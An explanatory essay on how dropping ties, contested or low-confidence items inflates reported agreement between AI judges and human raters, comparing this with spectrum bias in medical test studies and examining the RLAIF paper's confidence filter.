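# How leaving out hard cases inflates reported agreement between AI and human judges

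## What an agreement figure measures and how a filter changes it

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of output, usually text from another model, or picks the better of two outputs. Researchers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three versions. The judge can compare two answers to the same question and name a winner or declare a tie, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution at hand, which helps with mathematics. These methods substitute for human rating, which is slow and expensive.

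AI judges are most visibly used in benchmarks. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found AI judges in 46% of those from 2025, up from under 1% before 2023. Human evaluation had fallen to 43%. Judges also supply rewards for training other models, where their verdicts are called AI feedback. In the training of the language model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a judge compares responses with a fixed reference response when a task has no checkable answer. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related set-up, in which a judge marks a response against a list of criteria and training aims to raise the total mark. Judges are also used in safety checks. Since Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has tested every Claude model by having a judge model score transcripts of simulated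 conversations for misaligned behaviour. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, notes that a pass or fail from such a grader may decide whether a system goes into use.

To check whether an AI judge's verdicts can be trusted, researchers have people label a sample of the same items and count how often the judge and the people agree. Yang and colleagues found that only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human ratings. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges matched experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. But many validation studies removed ties, low-confidence labels or disputed items before computing the agreement figure. How much do these removals change the figure, and when do they make it misleading? How well does the figure reflect agreement on ambiguous or high-stakes cases, where oversight most needs a dependable judge?

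### The measures

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the AI judge and the human give the same verdict. Suppose each marks the same 100 answers pass or fail. They both pass 84 and both fail 4, so the agreement rate is 88%. Of the other 12, each passes six that the other fails.

That sounds good until one notices that each of them passed 90 answers. Two markers who passed 90% of answers at random, without reading any, would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected agreement rescales the figure so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is

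kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here comes to 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. With passes and fails in equal number, chance would give 50%, and the same 88% would earn a kappa of 0.76.

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that other versions differ mainly in how they estimate chance. Randolph's kappa assumes that every label is equally likely. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance from the labels people gave. It can also handle varying numbers of raters and treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. The paper also points out that all of these measures assume interchangeable human raters who make random errors, whereas a language model's errors tend to be systematic.

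Correcting for chance can also make agreement look too low. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, one set of marks matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the marks fell in one category. Safety grades are often concentrated in the same way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, which seems sensible.

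When several people rate an item, researchers usually combine their ratings into a pooled label, the majority or the median, and treat it as the correct answer. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, object that a single correct rating may not exist for subjective qualities. Any claim that an AI judge does as well as a person depends on the human baseline, which is how much humans agree with one another.

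If four people pass an answer and one fails it, the pooled label is "pass", and a judge that passes the answer scores 100%. If the human baseline is instead calculated by comparing the five people in pairs, only six of the ten pairs agree, so the baseline is 60%. The judge appears far better than the people, although it only matched the majority. A matched human baseline holds out each person in turn and compares that person's label with the pooled label of the other four. Four of the five people match, so this baseline is 80%.

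Published studies do make the unmatched comparison. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labelled 30 responses, and their agreement with one another was 0.56 on Gwet's AC1, a scale that corrects for chance. The judges' majority vote scored 0.72 against the human majority vote, with a raw accuracy of 86.2%, and the paper concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as people. A rough calculation suggests how much of that lead comes from using majority votes. If the labels were yes or no in about equal numbers, which is consistent with the judges' two figures, an AC1 of 0.56 means that two people agreed 78% of the time. People who agree that often and err independently are each right about 87% of the time. A majority of five such people is right 98% of the time, and one more person of the same quality would match that majority on about 86% of items. On these assumptions,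 the judges performed like one more human rater. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports the same pattern in its own data and attributes it to averaging, which smooths out individual noise.

The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports comparable agreement figures for its judge and its human annotators. The judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

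An agreement figure also depends on which humans the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used one judge to score 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't guessing, since one crowdworker's ratings predicted the others' at about 0.62. Studies of AI judges take human labels as the truth, or reference standard, and in this study the two panels supplied different standards.

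### A weighted average

Any overall agreement rate is a weighted average. Sort the items into types, by whatever rule, and

overall agreement = the sum, over all types, of (share of items of that type × agreement rate on that type).

Suppose a judge matches the pooled label on 90% of clear items and 60% of contested items (those on which the human raters disagree).

| Items counted | Share contested | Calculation | Overall agreement |
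|---|---|---|---|
| Study sample, everything kept | 30% | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 | 81% |
| Same sample, contested items dropped | 0% | 1.0 × 0.9 | 90% |
| Real workload | 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 72% |

Leaving out hard cases changes the case mix, the proportions of easy and hard items, while the judge stays the same. Someone who reads "90%" and expects one disagreement in ten will find nearly three in ten once the hard cases are included. Medical researchers use the term spectrum bias for this kind of error, in which a test's accuracy is judged on a case mix unlike the one it will be used on.

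A filter is any rule that removes items before agreement is computed. It changes the figure by the share of items removed, multiplied by the gap in agreement between the kept items and the removed ones. If a filter removes 30% of items and agreement is 30 points higher on the kept items, the figure rises by nine points. A filter that removes 2% of items can't move the figure by more than two points. Even removing half of the items doesn't change the figure if the judge agrees equally often on both halves. If the judge agrees more often on the removed items, the filter lowers the figure.

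A reader who knows only the filtered figure of 90% and the 30% of cases removed can calculate a range for the unfiltered figure. It is between 63%, if the AI judge disagreed with the human judges on every removed case, and 93%, if it agreed with them on every one. That range is wide, but a reader who doesn't know the share removed can't calculate even that.

In practice, AI judges' agreement with human labels varies by item type. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four AI judges on humanitarian situation reports, half written by professionals and half by machines. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the human labels on 94% of the professional items and 88% of the machine items, or about 91% overall. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, kappa was 0.76 on the professional items but 0.47 on the machine items. Validating Luna only on professional reports would therefore have made it look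 much better at judging machine text than it was.

An agreement figure also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct responses (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). This judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time when half the responses are correct, and 88% of the time when nine in ten are correct.

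The identity is exact only for the agreement rate. Kappa and alpha also correct for chance agreement, which is recomputed on the items that remain, so a filter changes both the observed agreement and the correction. The combined effect can be large. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an AI judge and a person checked 521 fields of bibliographic entries and reached a kappa of 0.67. Leaving out two of the nine kinds of field raised it to 0.84. Some of the disagreement on those two kinds arose because the judge and the person followed different rules for the identifiers of a preprint and its published version. The paper reports both kappas, and also that replacing the judge's labels with the person's barely changed its accuracy results.

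### Common filters

Five filters come up often in studies of AI judges:

- Dropping ties. If the person or the judge calls two answers equal, the comparison leaves the count.
- Keeping confident labels. Human raters state how sure they are of each choice, and only the sure choices count.
- Keeping unanimous items. Any item on which the raters split goes.
- Comparing only very unequal systems. When a strong model's answers face a weak model's, most pairs have an obvious winner. This selection happens before anyone labels anything, so a paper may not list it as an exclusion.
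- Keeping items on which the judge is sure. The judge abstains or declares a tie on the rest, which lowers its coverage, the share of items on which it gives a verdict that counts.

*MindTailor* (2026), a system that writes emotional support messages, offers a recent example of the tie filter. Its developers compared three AI judges with psychology experts. On one way of turning the experts' ratings into wins, losses and ties, agreement ran from 60% to 69% with ties in and from 70% to 77% with ties out. Much of that rise may be plain arithmetic. With three possible verdicts a guesser is right a third of the time, and with two, half the time. Correct for guessing of that kind, and the best judge stays at about 0.54, the next moves from 0.46 to 0.48, and the weakest stays at 0.40. The gain of eight to ten points all but vanishes. (If ties were much rarer than wins, chance agreement with ties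 in would be higher than a third, and some of the gain would survive.)

A filter based on the judge's certainty removes hard items even though it doesn't use the human labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where judges compared search results, one judge reached 93% accuracy on a test set once its ties were excluded, and the judges declared more ties when the two passages were closer in relevance. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that when its two AI judges disagreed about whether an answer to a riddle was right, human markers disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. Keeping only the items on which the judges agree therefore removes many of the items that humans dispute.

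Some studies keep the difficult items but score them generously. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. How much this raised the kappas depends on how many cases were ambiguous. In the worked example above, counting the contested items as agreements would give 93%, more than dropping them would.

### Hard items and costly errors

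"Hard" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a filter aimed at one can miss the others. Humans may disagree about an item, such as which of two poems is more moving. Two answers may be close in quality, whoever is judging. Or the correct answer may be difficult to work out. For example, a long proof with one bad step is invalid, but five tired readers may all judge it valid. A rule that keeps only unanimous items would remove the poems and keep the proof with the wrong label.

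Human disagreement also doesn't reliably mark the items that are hard for an AI judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 AI judges rate the same 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan used. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the aspect being rated, and called an item hard for a group when the group's ratings were far from the prediction. Hardness for people and hardness for AI judges correlated at only 0.15. When the task was to check a summary's facts against the article, 75% of items were hard for the AI judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, meaning how well the summary hangs together, 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for people.

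Leaving out hard pairs is easiest to justify when "hard" means that the two texts are close in quality, because errors on those pairs have little effect on a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Each text has a strength, and the probability that one text beats another is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in strength. That probability is 50% at d = 0 and 95% at d = 3. Under the model, a wrong verdict on a close pair is almost as likely as a right one, so it barely changes the ranking, while a wrong verdict on a far-apart pair distorts it much more. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all matched the human choice 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more the errors fell on far-apart pairs, the worse the ranking was. They add that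 close pairs will matter more as the systems being compared become closer in quality, which is already the case at the top of many leaderboards.

"High-stakes" differs from all of these because it describes how serious an error would be, and an error can be very serious even on an item that is easy to judge. An agreement rate gives every item the same weight. Suppose 20 of 1,000 chatbot responses contain dangerous instructions and every human rater can see which ones. A judge that passes all 1,000 misses all 20 dangerous responses but still has an agreement rate of 98%, with a kappa of 0. Dropping contested items would leave the rate at 98%, because the raters agree on every label.

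## Medical tests tried on the very sick and the very healthy

Doctors ran into the same problem half a century ago with a blood test for bowel cancer. Some tumours release a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, and doctors hoped that a raised level would reveal a cancer before it caused symptoms. The test did well in patients with advanced disease, but the level depends heavily on how far the cancer has spread. In one series of rectal cancer patients, the level was high in none of those at the earliest stage, 23% at the second, 50% at the third and 90% at the most advanced. Jubert, Talbott and Maycroft (1978), in *Characteristics of adenocarcinomas of the colorectum*, found a raised level in only 58% of 97 colorectal cancer patients tested before treatment. Patients with a normal level more often had early tumours, which are the ones screening is meant to find. *Screening for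 colorectal cancer* (1981) lists CEA among the screening tests that doctors had by then abandoned.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, tried to explain why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start, using CEA as one example. They found two recurring faults. The first was a lack of independence, where the person reading the test knows the diagnosis or the person making the diagnosis knows the test result. The second was the choice of patients. Unless a study includes a wide enough variety of both sick and well people, the test can look better than it is at confirming disease and at ruling it out. The second fault came to be called spectrum bias, although Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that the 1978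 paper didn't use the phrase.

### Why both scores rise

Many tests measure a quantity, and the result is positive when it passes a cut-off. Because no measurement is exact, a patient whose true level is just above the cut-off may test negative, while one whose level is far above it will test positive even if the measurement is somewhat off. The error rate therefore depends on how many people in the sample are near the cut-off. Advanced disease tends to raise people's levels far above it, so a study that recruits only advanced cases will find few missed diagnoses and a high sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive).

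The choice of people without the disease matters just as much. Doctors usually order a test for someone with symptoms, so a patient who doesn't have the disease often has another condition, which may also cause a positive result. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but can also rise in kidney failure and in high blood pressure of the lungs. Healthy volunteers have none of these conditions, so a study that uses them as its comparison group will have few false positives and a high specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

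An imaginary test for bowel cancer catches 90% of advanced cancers and 70% of early ones. It gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people and 30% of people with an inflamed bowel. One team tries it on 100 patients with advanced cancer and 100 healthy volunteers. Another team tries it on 200 patients as they arrive at a clinic. Of these, 50 have advanced cancer, 50 have early cancer, 50 have an inflamed bowel but no cancer, and 50 are healthy.

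| Test result | Advanced cancer | Healthy volunteers | Clinic patients with cancer | Clinic patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Negative | 10 | 90 | 20 | 80 |

The volunteer study reports a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and the clinic study reports 80% for both, although the test is the same. Sensitivity is a weighted average over the sick, and specificity is a weighted average over the well. The volunteer study left out the hard cases in both groups, so they have zero weight in both averages.

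Researchers call the volunteer study a case-control design because they recruit people known to be ill and, separately, people known to be well. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the two groups as the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". In a cohort or cross-sectional design, researchers instead recruit people who share a complaint and find out afterwards who has the disease. Among studies of AI judges, the closest equivalent to a case-control design is a test that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

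Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a test in two kinds of population, varying how common the disease was in each. When a fifth of people had the disease and everyone's true values formed a single bell curve, with many close to the cut-off, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When a fifth had it but the values formed two separate humps, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. A researcher who takes the sick from a hospital and the well from the community can easily end up with two humps. They also give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are either definitely pregnant or accompanying a pregnant friend. The test would look less accurate in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

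### How large the difference is

The urine dipstick gives an unusually clean measurement because the comparison took place within a single group of patients. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied 366 consecutive adults at an emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine test for a suspected infection. Before seeing any results, each doctor wrote down the patient's symptoms and an estimate of the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who didn't know the estimates then ran the dipstick and grew a culture as the reference standard.

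Among the 107 patients whom the doctors thought more likely than not to be infected, the dipstick detected 92% of infections, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 82% to 98%. Among the other 259, it detected 56%. The abstract gives the interval for that figure as 3% to 79%, which is so lopsided that the lower end is probably a misprint, but the gap is still large. Someone who tested the dipstick only on patients with textbook symptoms would expect it to miss about one infection in twelve, but it missed more than four in ten among the less obvious patients. A doctor's prior suspicion plays much the same role here as a human rater's confidence does in a study of AI judges.

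One dipstick doesn't say much about tests in general. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, gathered 184 studies of 218 tests from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They asked whether studies with a particular design flaw reported better results than studies of the same test without it. For that they needed a single number for a test's performance, and they used the diagnostic odds ratio:

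diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives).

A useless test has a diagnostic odds ratio of 1. In the imaginary example, the ratio is (90 × 90) / (10 × 10) = 81 in the volunteer study and (80 × 80) / (20 × 20) = 16 in the clinic study. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the flawed design's odds ratio divided by the sound design's, which is about 5 here. A value above 1 means the flawed design makes the test look better.

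Lijmer and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that recruited the sick and the well separately. Studies that checked positive and negative results against different reference standards also overstated performance, by a factor of 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3). Studies that didn't describe their patients had higher odds ratios too, by a factor of 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7). Odds grow much faster than percentages, so the differences in sensitivity and specificity are smaller than these ratios suggest. For a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, tripling the odds ratio is equivalent to raising both to about 87%, which cuts the apparent error rate by more than a third.

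Patrick Bossuyt, one of Lijmer's co-authors, helped to lead a larger analysis in 2006. It covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which the earlier work had used. The researchers modelled the logarithm of each study's odds ratio as a sum of contributions from the test, the cut-off and each feature of the study's design, so that the effect of one flaw wasn't attributed to another. For studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the relative diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9. People often remember that number, but it establishes very little on its own, because its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37 and only five of the 487 studies had used the design. Those five came from two meta-analyses, and the overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

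The 2006 results for milder kinds of selection are more solid. Studies that didn't take every eligible patient in turn had odds ratios 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1), and those that collected data retrospectively had odds ratios 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2). The researchers suggested that early studies of a test may leave out the more complicated patients, which is similar to what a filter does to a set of chatbot answers.

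Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. When emergency clinicians scanned consecutive patients, they caught 70% of clots and cleared 89% of patients without one. Other studies, which hadn't taken patients consecutively, reported catching 100% of clots and clearing 92% to 100% of patients without one. Pavlou and colleagues suspect that those studies dropped complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results. The people doing the scans may also have differed, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

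They also describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, which measured accuracy as 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. A ratio that size makes sense for odds but not for percentages. The same problem affects AI systems that read medical images. Pavlou and colleagues warn that validating such a system on clear cases and clear non-cases leaves out other illnesses that can look like the disease, which may inflate the system's measured performance.

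Researchers still use the case-control design despite decades of these warnings and reporting rules such as STARD, partly because it is convenient. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for Lyme disease, included 57 case-control studies and only 18 cross-sectional ones. Its reviewers rated every case-control study at high risk of bias, reasoning that the design excludes all the patients who are difficult to diagnose. In *Kidney injury molecule 1 in the early detection of acute kidney injury* (2025), reviewers found a high risk of bias in how 14 of 41 studies selected patients.

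### Where selection changed little or lowered the score

Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had odds ratios half as high as other studies (0.5, 0.3 to 0.9). The researchers suggested that patients who almost certainly have the disease may skip the test and go straight to further care, while those who almost certainly don't may never be referred, which leaves mostly uncertain cases. They also noted that if a study leaves out clear-cut cases to avoid an expensive or invasive reference standard, it will underestimate accuracy. The effect of leaving out cases therefore depends on whether they were easy or hard.

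Sometimes the difference is small. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* pooled trials of a blood marker used to distinguish patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients whose bodies are inflamed for other reasons. Some trials had added healthy people to the comparison group, which should make the task easier. The probability that the marker was higher in a random sepsis patient than in a random person from the comparison group was 0.90 in the six trials with healthy people and 0.85 in the four without. *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease*, an infection spread by insects, found a sensitivity of 96% in studies that used blood-bank samples and 88% in field studies. That gap is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

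Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for spectrum bias more directly in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*. The Xpert test looks for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in tissue or pus from the spine. In nine studies that used a broad reference standard, combining evidence such as cultures, tissue samples and clinical findings, its pooled sensitivity was 77% and its specificity was close to 100%. Four of the nine had recruited comparison patients whom nobody suspected of having spinal tuberculosis, so Ye and colleagues removed those four to see whether they had inflated the test's accuracy. Without them, sensitivity was 80%, specificity was 99%, and the diagnostic odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, so the test looked slightly better, if anything.

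The test itself may explain this result. Easy comparison patients can only raise specificity, which had little room to rise because a test that looks for the bacterium's own DNA gives few false alarms whoever the comparison patients are. The check also doesn't rule out a moderate effect on sensitivity, since the confidence interval from the five remaining studies ran from 59% to 92%.

Changing the reference standard had a far larger effect. When Ye and colleagues pooled six studies that had used bacterial culture alone, sensitivity rose to 94%, specificity fell to 62% and the odds ratio dropped to 26. Culture misses many real cases of spinal tuberculosis because the lesions contain few bacteria, so some of Xpert's correct detections are counted as false positives. Narayanan's two panels of summary raters differed in a similar way, so the judge's score depended on which panel it was compared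 with.

Boschetti, Nilius and colleagues (2024), in *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, found no consistent inflation either. They compared 308 studies of tests for blood clots and related disorders, using earlier reviewers' quality ratings. Studies with doubtful patient selection had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.36 to 1.51), so the effect could go in either direction. Among laboratory tests, the doubtful studies reported a sensitivity almost 8 points lower and a specificity 16 points higher, and opposite shifts like these partly cancel out in an odds ratio. The comparison is also less specific than Lijmer's, because a "doubtful" rating covered every kind of problem with patient selection, including cases where the reviewers couldn't tell how a study had found its patients.

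These studies make it reasonable to expect a threefold inflation of the odds when a test is tried on separate groups of the sick and the well. That factor cannot be used to correct a published figure, because the inflation varies with how often a test fails on the patients who were left out, which has to be measured for each test.

### Bias or effect

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. They cite Mulherin and Miller, whose 2002 article *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?* raised the question. Pavlou and colleagues report a related argument, that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. If a dipstick detects 92% of infections in patients with textbook symptoms, then 92% is the correct figure for those patients, and the mistake is applying it to others.

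Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use "spectrum effect" and "spectrum bias" to mean different things. They reanalysed a French study of the cervical smear test, in which a pathologist examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. As the reference standard, all 1,781 women also had the cervix inspected under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Most had come for routine screening, and the rest were at a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear.

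| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

Here sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions. Cases at a referral clinic are often more advanced, which would help to explain the higher sensitivity. But the women without disease at the clinic had all had a previous abnormal smear, so they were more likely than healthy volunteers to cause a false alarm. Other tests show a similar pattern. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity was significantly associated with prevalence, meaning how common the disease was. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. Prevalence differed by 57 points between the two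 groups of women, so at that rate specificity would drop by 6 to 28 points, compared with the smear test's actual drop of 34.

Part of the extra drop may have occurred because the pathologists knew, in routine work, why each woman was there. When two pathologists read the slides separately without that information and then settled their disagreements, specificity at the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77%. Elie and Coste take this as a sign that knowing the context had influenced the readers, although a second reader and a consensus procedure would probably have raised specificity anyway.

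The last row of the table gives the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this factor. Elie and Coste call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios differ as well, because then a doctor who uses the wrong group's figures will draw the wrong conclusion about a patient. In the routine readings, a woman's age produced a spectrum effect but no spectrum bias, because it affected sensitivity and specificity but, after adjustment for other factors, not the likelihood ratios. The setting produced both an effect and a bias.

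The likelihood ratio of a positive smear was 12.3 at routine screening and 2.3 at the referral clinic, and each figure was correct for its own setting. About 5% of the women at routine screening had disease, so a positive smear there raised a woman's probability of disease to about 41%. A doctor who used the referral clinic's ratio would have told her it was 12%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a fictional case where the error goes in the opposite direction. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which one in ten of the practice's patients with a cough or cold has. In a case-control study, with patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so a positive result in the doctor's practice would be right 78% of the time. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and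 92%, so a positive result would be right only half the time. A doctor who trusted the case-control figures would prescribe many unnecessary antibiotics.

The argument for "effect" also applies to AI judges. An agreement rate measured on clear items is correct for those items, as long as it is reported as covering only them. It also helps to apply Elie and Coste's test, which is whether the difference between groups would change what anyone concludes from a verdict. If it wouldn't, the narrow sample does little practical harm.

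### Officers who assessed drivers already under arrest

Spectrum bias can affect studies of human judgment as well as studies of laboratory tests. American courts have relied on one example, studies of police officers trained as drug recognition experts. These officers question and examine a driver, then give an opinion on whether drugs have impaired the driver and, if so, what kind of drug. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examined the three studies that prosecutors usually cite as evidence that these opinions are accurate.

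The best-known figure comes from a 1986 field study by Compton. Specially trained officers said that all 173 drivers in the study had taken drugs other than alcohol, and blood tests found such drugs in 94% of them. Other officers, without the training, had already arrested every driver as impaired, and the study kept only those whose impairment was apparent on a brief examination. Nearly three-quarters had taken more than one drug. Kane points out that a coin would have been right just as often when it came up "drugs", because 94% of the drivers had drugs in their blood. On the chance-corrected scale used for AI judges, the officers' agreement with the blood tests would be exactly 0, because they gave the same answer for every driver.

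The 94% also includes cases in which the officer named the wrong kind of drug but the laboratory found some drug. Officers identified 91% of drivers who had taken phencyclidine (PCP) but only 19% of those who had taken cocaine, and Kane treats such figures as upper limits. Another field study, by Adler, reported that laboratory analysis supported the officers' decisions in 83.5% of cases, but a decision could count as supported if the officer named three drugs and got one right. By a stricter count, officers correctly predicted the laboratory's findings for 43% of drivers.

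In the remaining study, by Bigelow, researchers varied the difficulty of the cases in a laboratory by giving healthy young men different doses of the same drugs. For every drug tested this way, officers were worse at spotting the men on the lower dose. Yet the accuracy figures the researchers highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

Kane reviewed the studies alone, and the review leaves open whether trained officers are good at recognising drugs. The field studies could hardly measure this because, with 26 exceptions in Adler's study, they tested a driver's blood or urine only after an officer had decided that drugs were present.

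## AI feedback on summaries, checked only where human raters were confident

Studies of AI judges can also select cases by how sure someone was about them, as an influential study of AI feedback did. Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The study, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when a language model makes the comparisons instead. It estimated the cost at about 6 cents a comparison, against 67 cents for a person.

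The main result was that models trained on AI feedback wrote summaries that people liked as much as those from models trained on human feedback. The final version, published in 2024, also reports that the AI judge agreed with human raters on 78% of summary comparisons, alongside a figure of 73–77% for agreement between people. The 78% covers only comparisons on which the human rater was confident, a restriction that does not apply to the 73–77%.

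### Making and checking the AI labels

The judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. It received instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries of the post, and in the most successful version it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Lee and colleagues recorded the probabilities that it would answer "1" or "2", so a label might be 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. Because language models often favour whichever answer they see first or last, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Even the largest PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The researchers kept those pairs, so the judge had full coverage.

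The human labels came from an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which paid raters compared summaries on a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Lee and colleagues reported how often the AI judge agreed with these labels, a rate they call AI labeler alignment. In this measure, an AI label of 0.6 to 0.4 counts as a full vote for the first summary, just as 0.99 to 0.01 would.

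For summaries, the check kept only pairs that the human had scored 1, 2, 8 or 9. The paper doesn't give the share of pairs this removed, but its 2023 version allows an estimate. The researchers sampled 15% of the training data at random, and the filter left 2,851 pairs. They put the whole dataset at about 92,000 comparisons, and 15% of that is 13,800, so the filter kept about 21%. If the training data were closer to the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues describe, it kept about 29%. The filter therefore seems to have removed seven or eight pairs in ten.

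If the filter kept 21% of pairs and the judge agreed with the human raters on 78% of them, its agreement over all pairs could be anything from 16% to 95%, depending on the excluded pairs. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires agreement figures by confidence level, which Lee and colleagues don't give.

They also tested the judge on two kinds of chatbot conversation, using preference data from Anthropic. In these tests, the judge had to pick the more helpful reply or the more harmful one, and they checked its choices against all the human labels.

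| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels in the check | Confident only | All | All |
| AI judge's agreement, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of a reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

The filter may not explain all of the six-to-nine-point gap between summaries and conversations, because the tasks differ in other ways. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and fired the lowest performers. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed poorly with the crowdworkers who labeled its conversations, as Gooding and Mansoor (2023) note in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so even an excellent judge can't match those labels very often.

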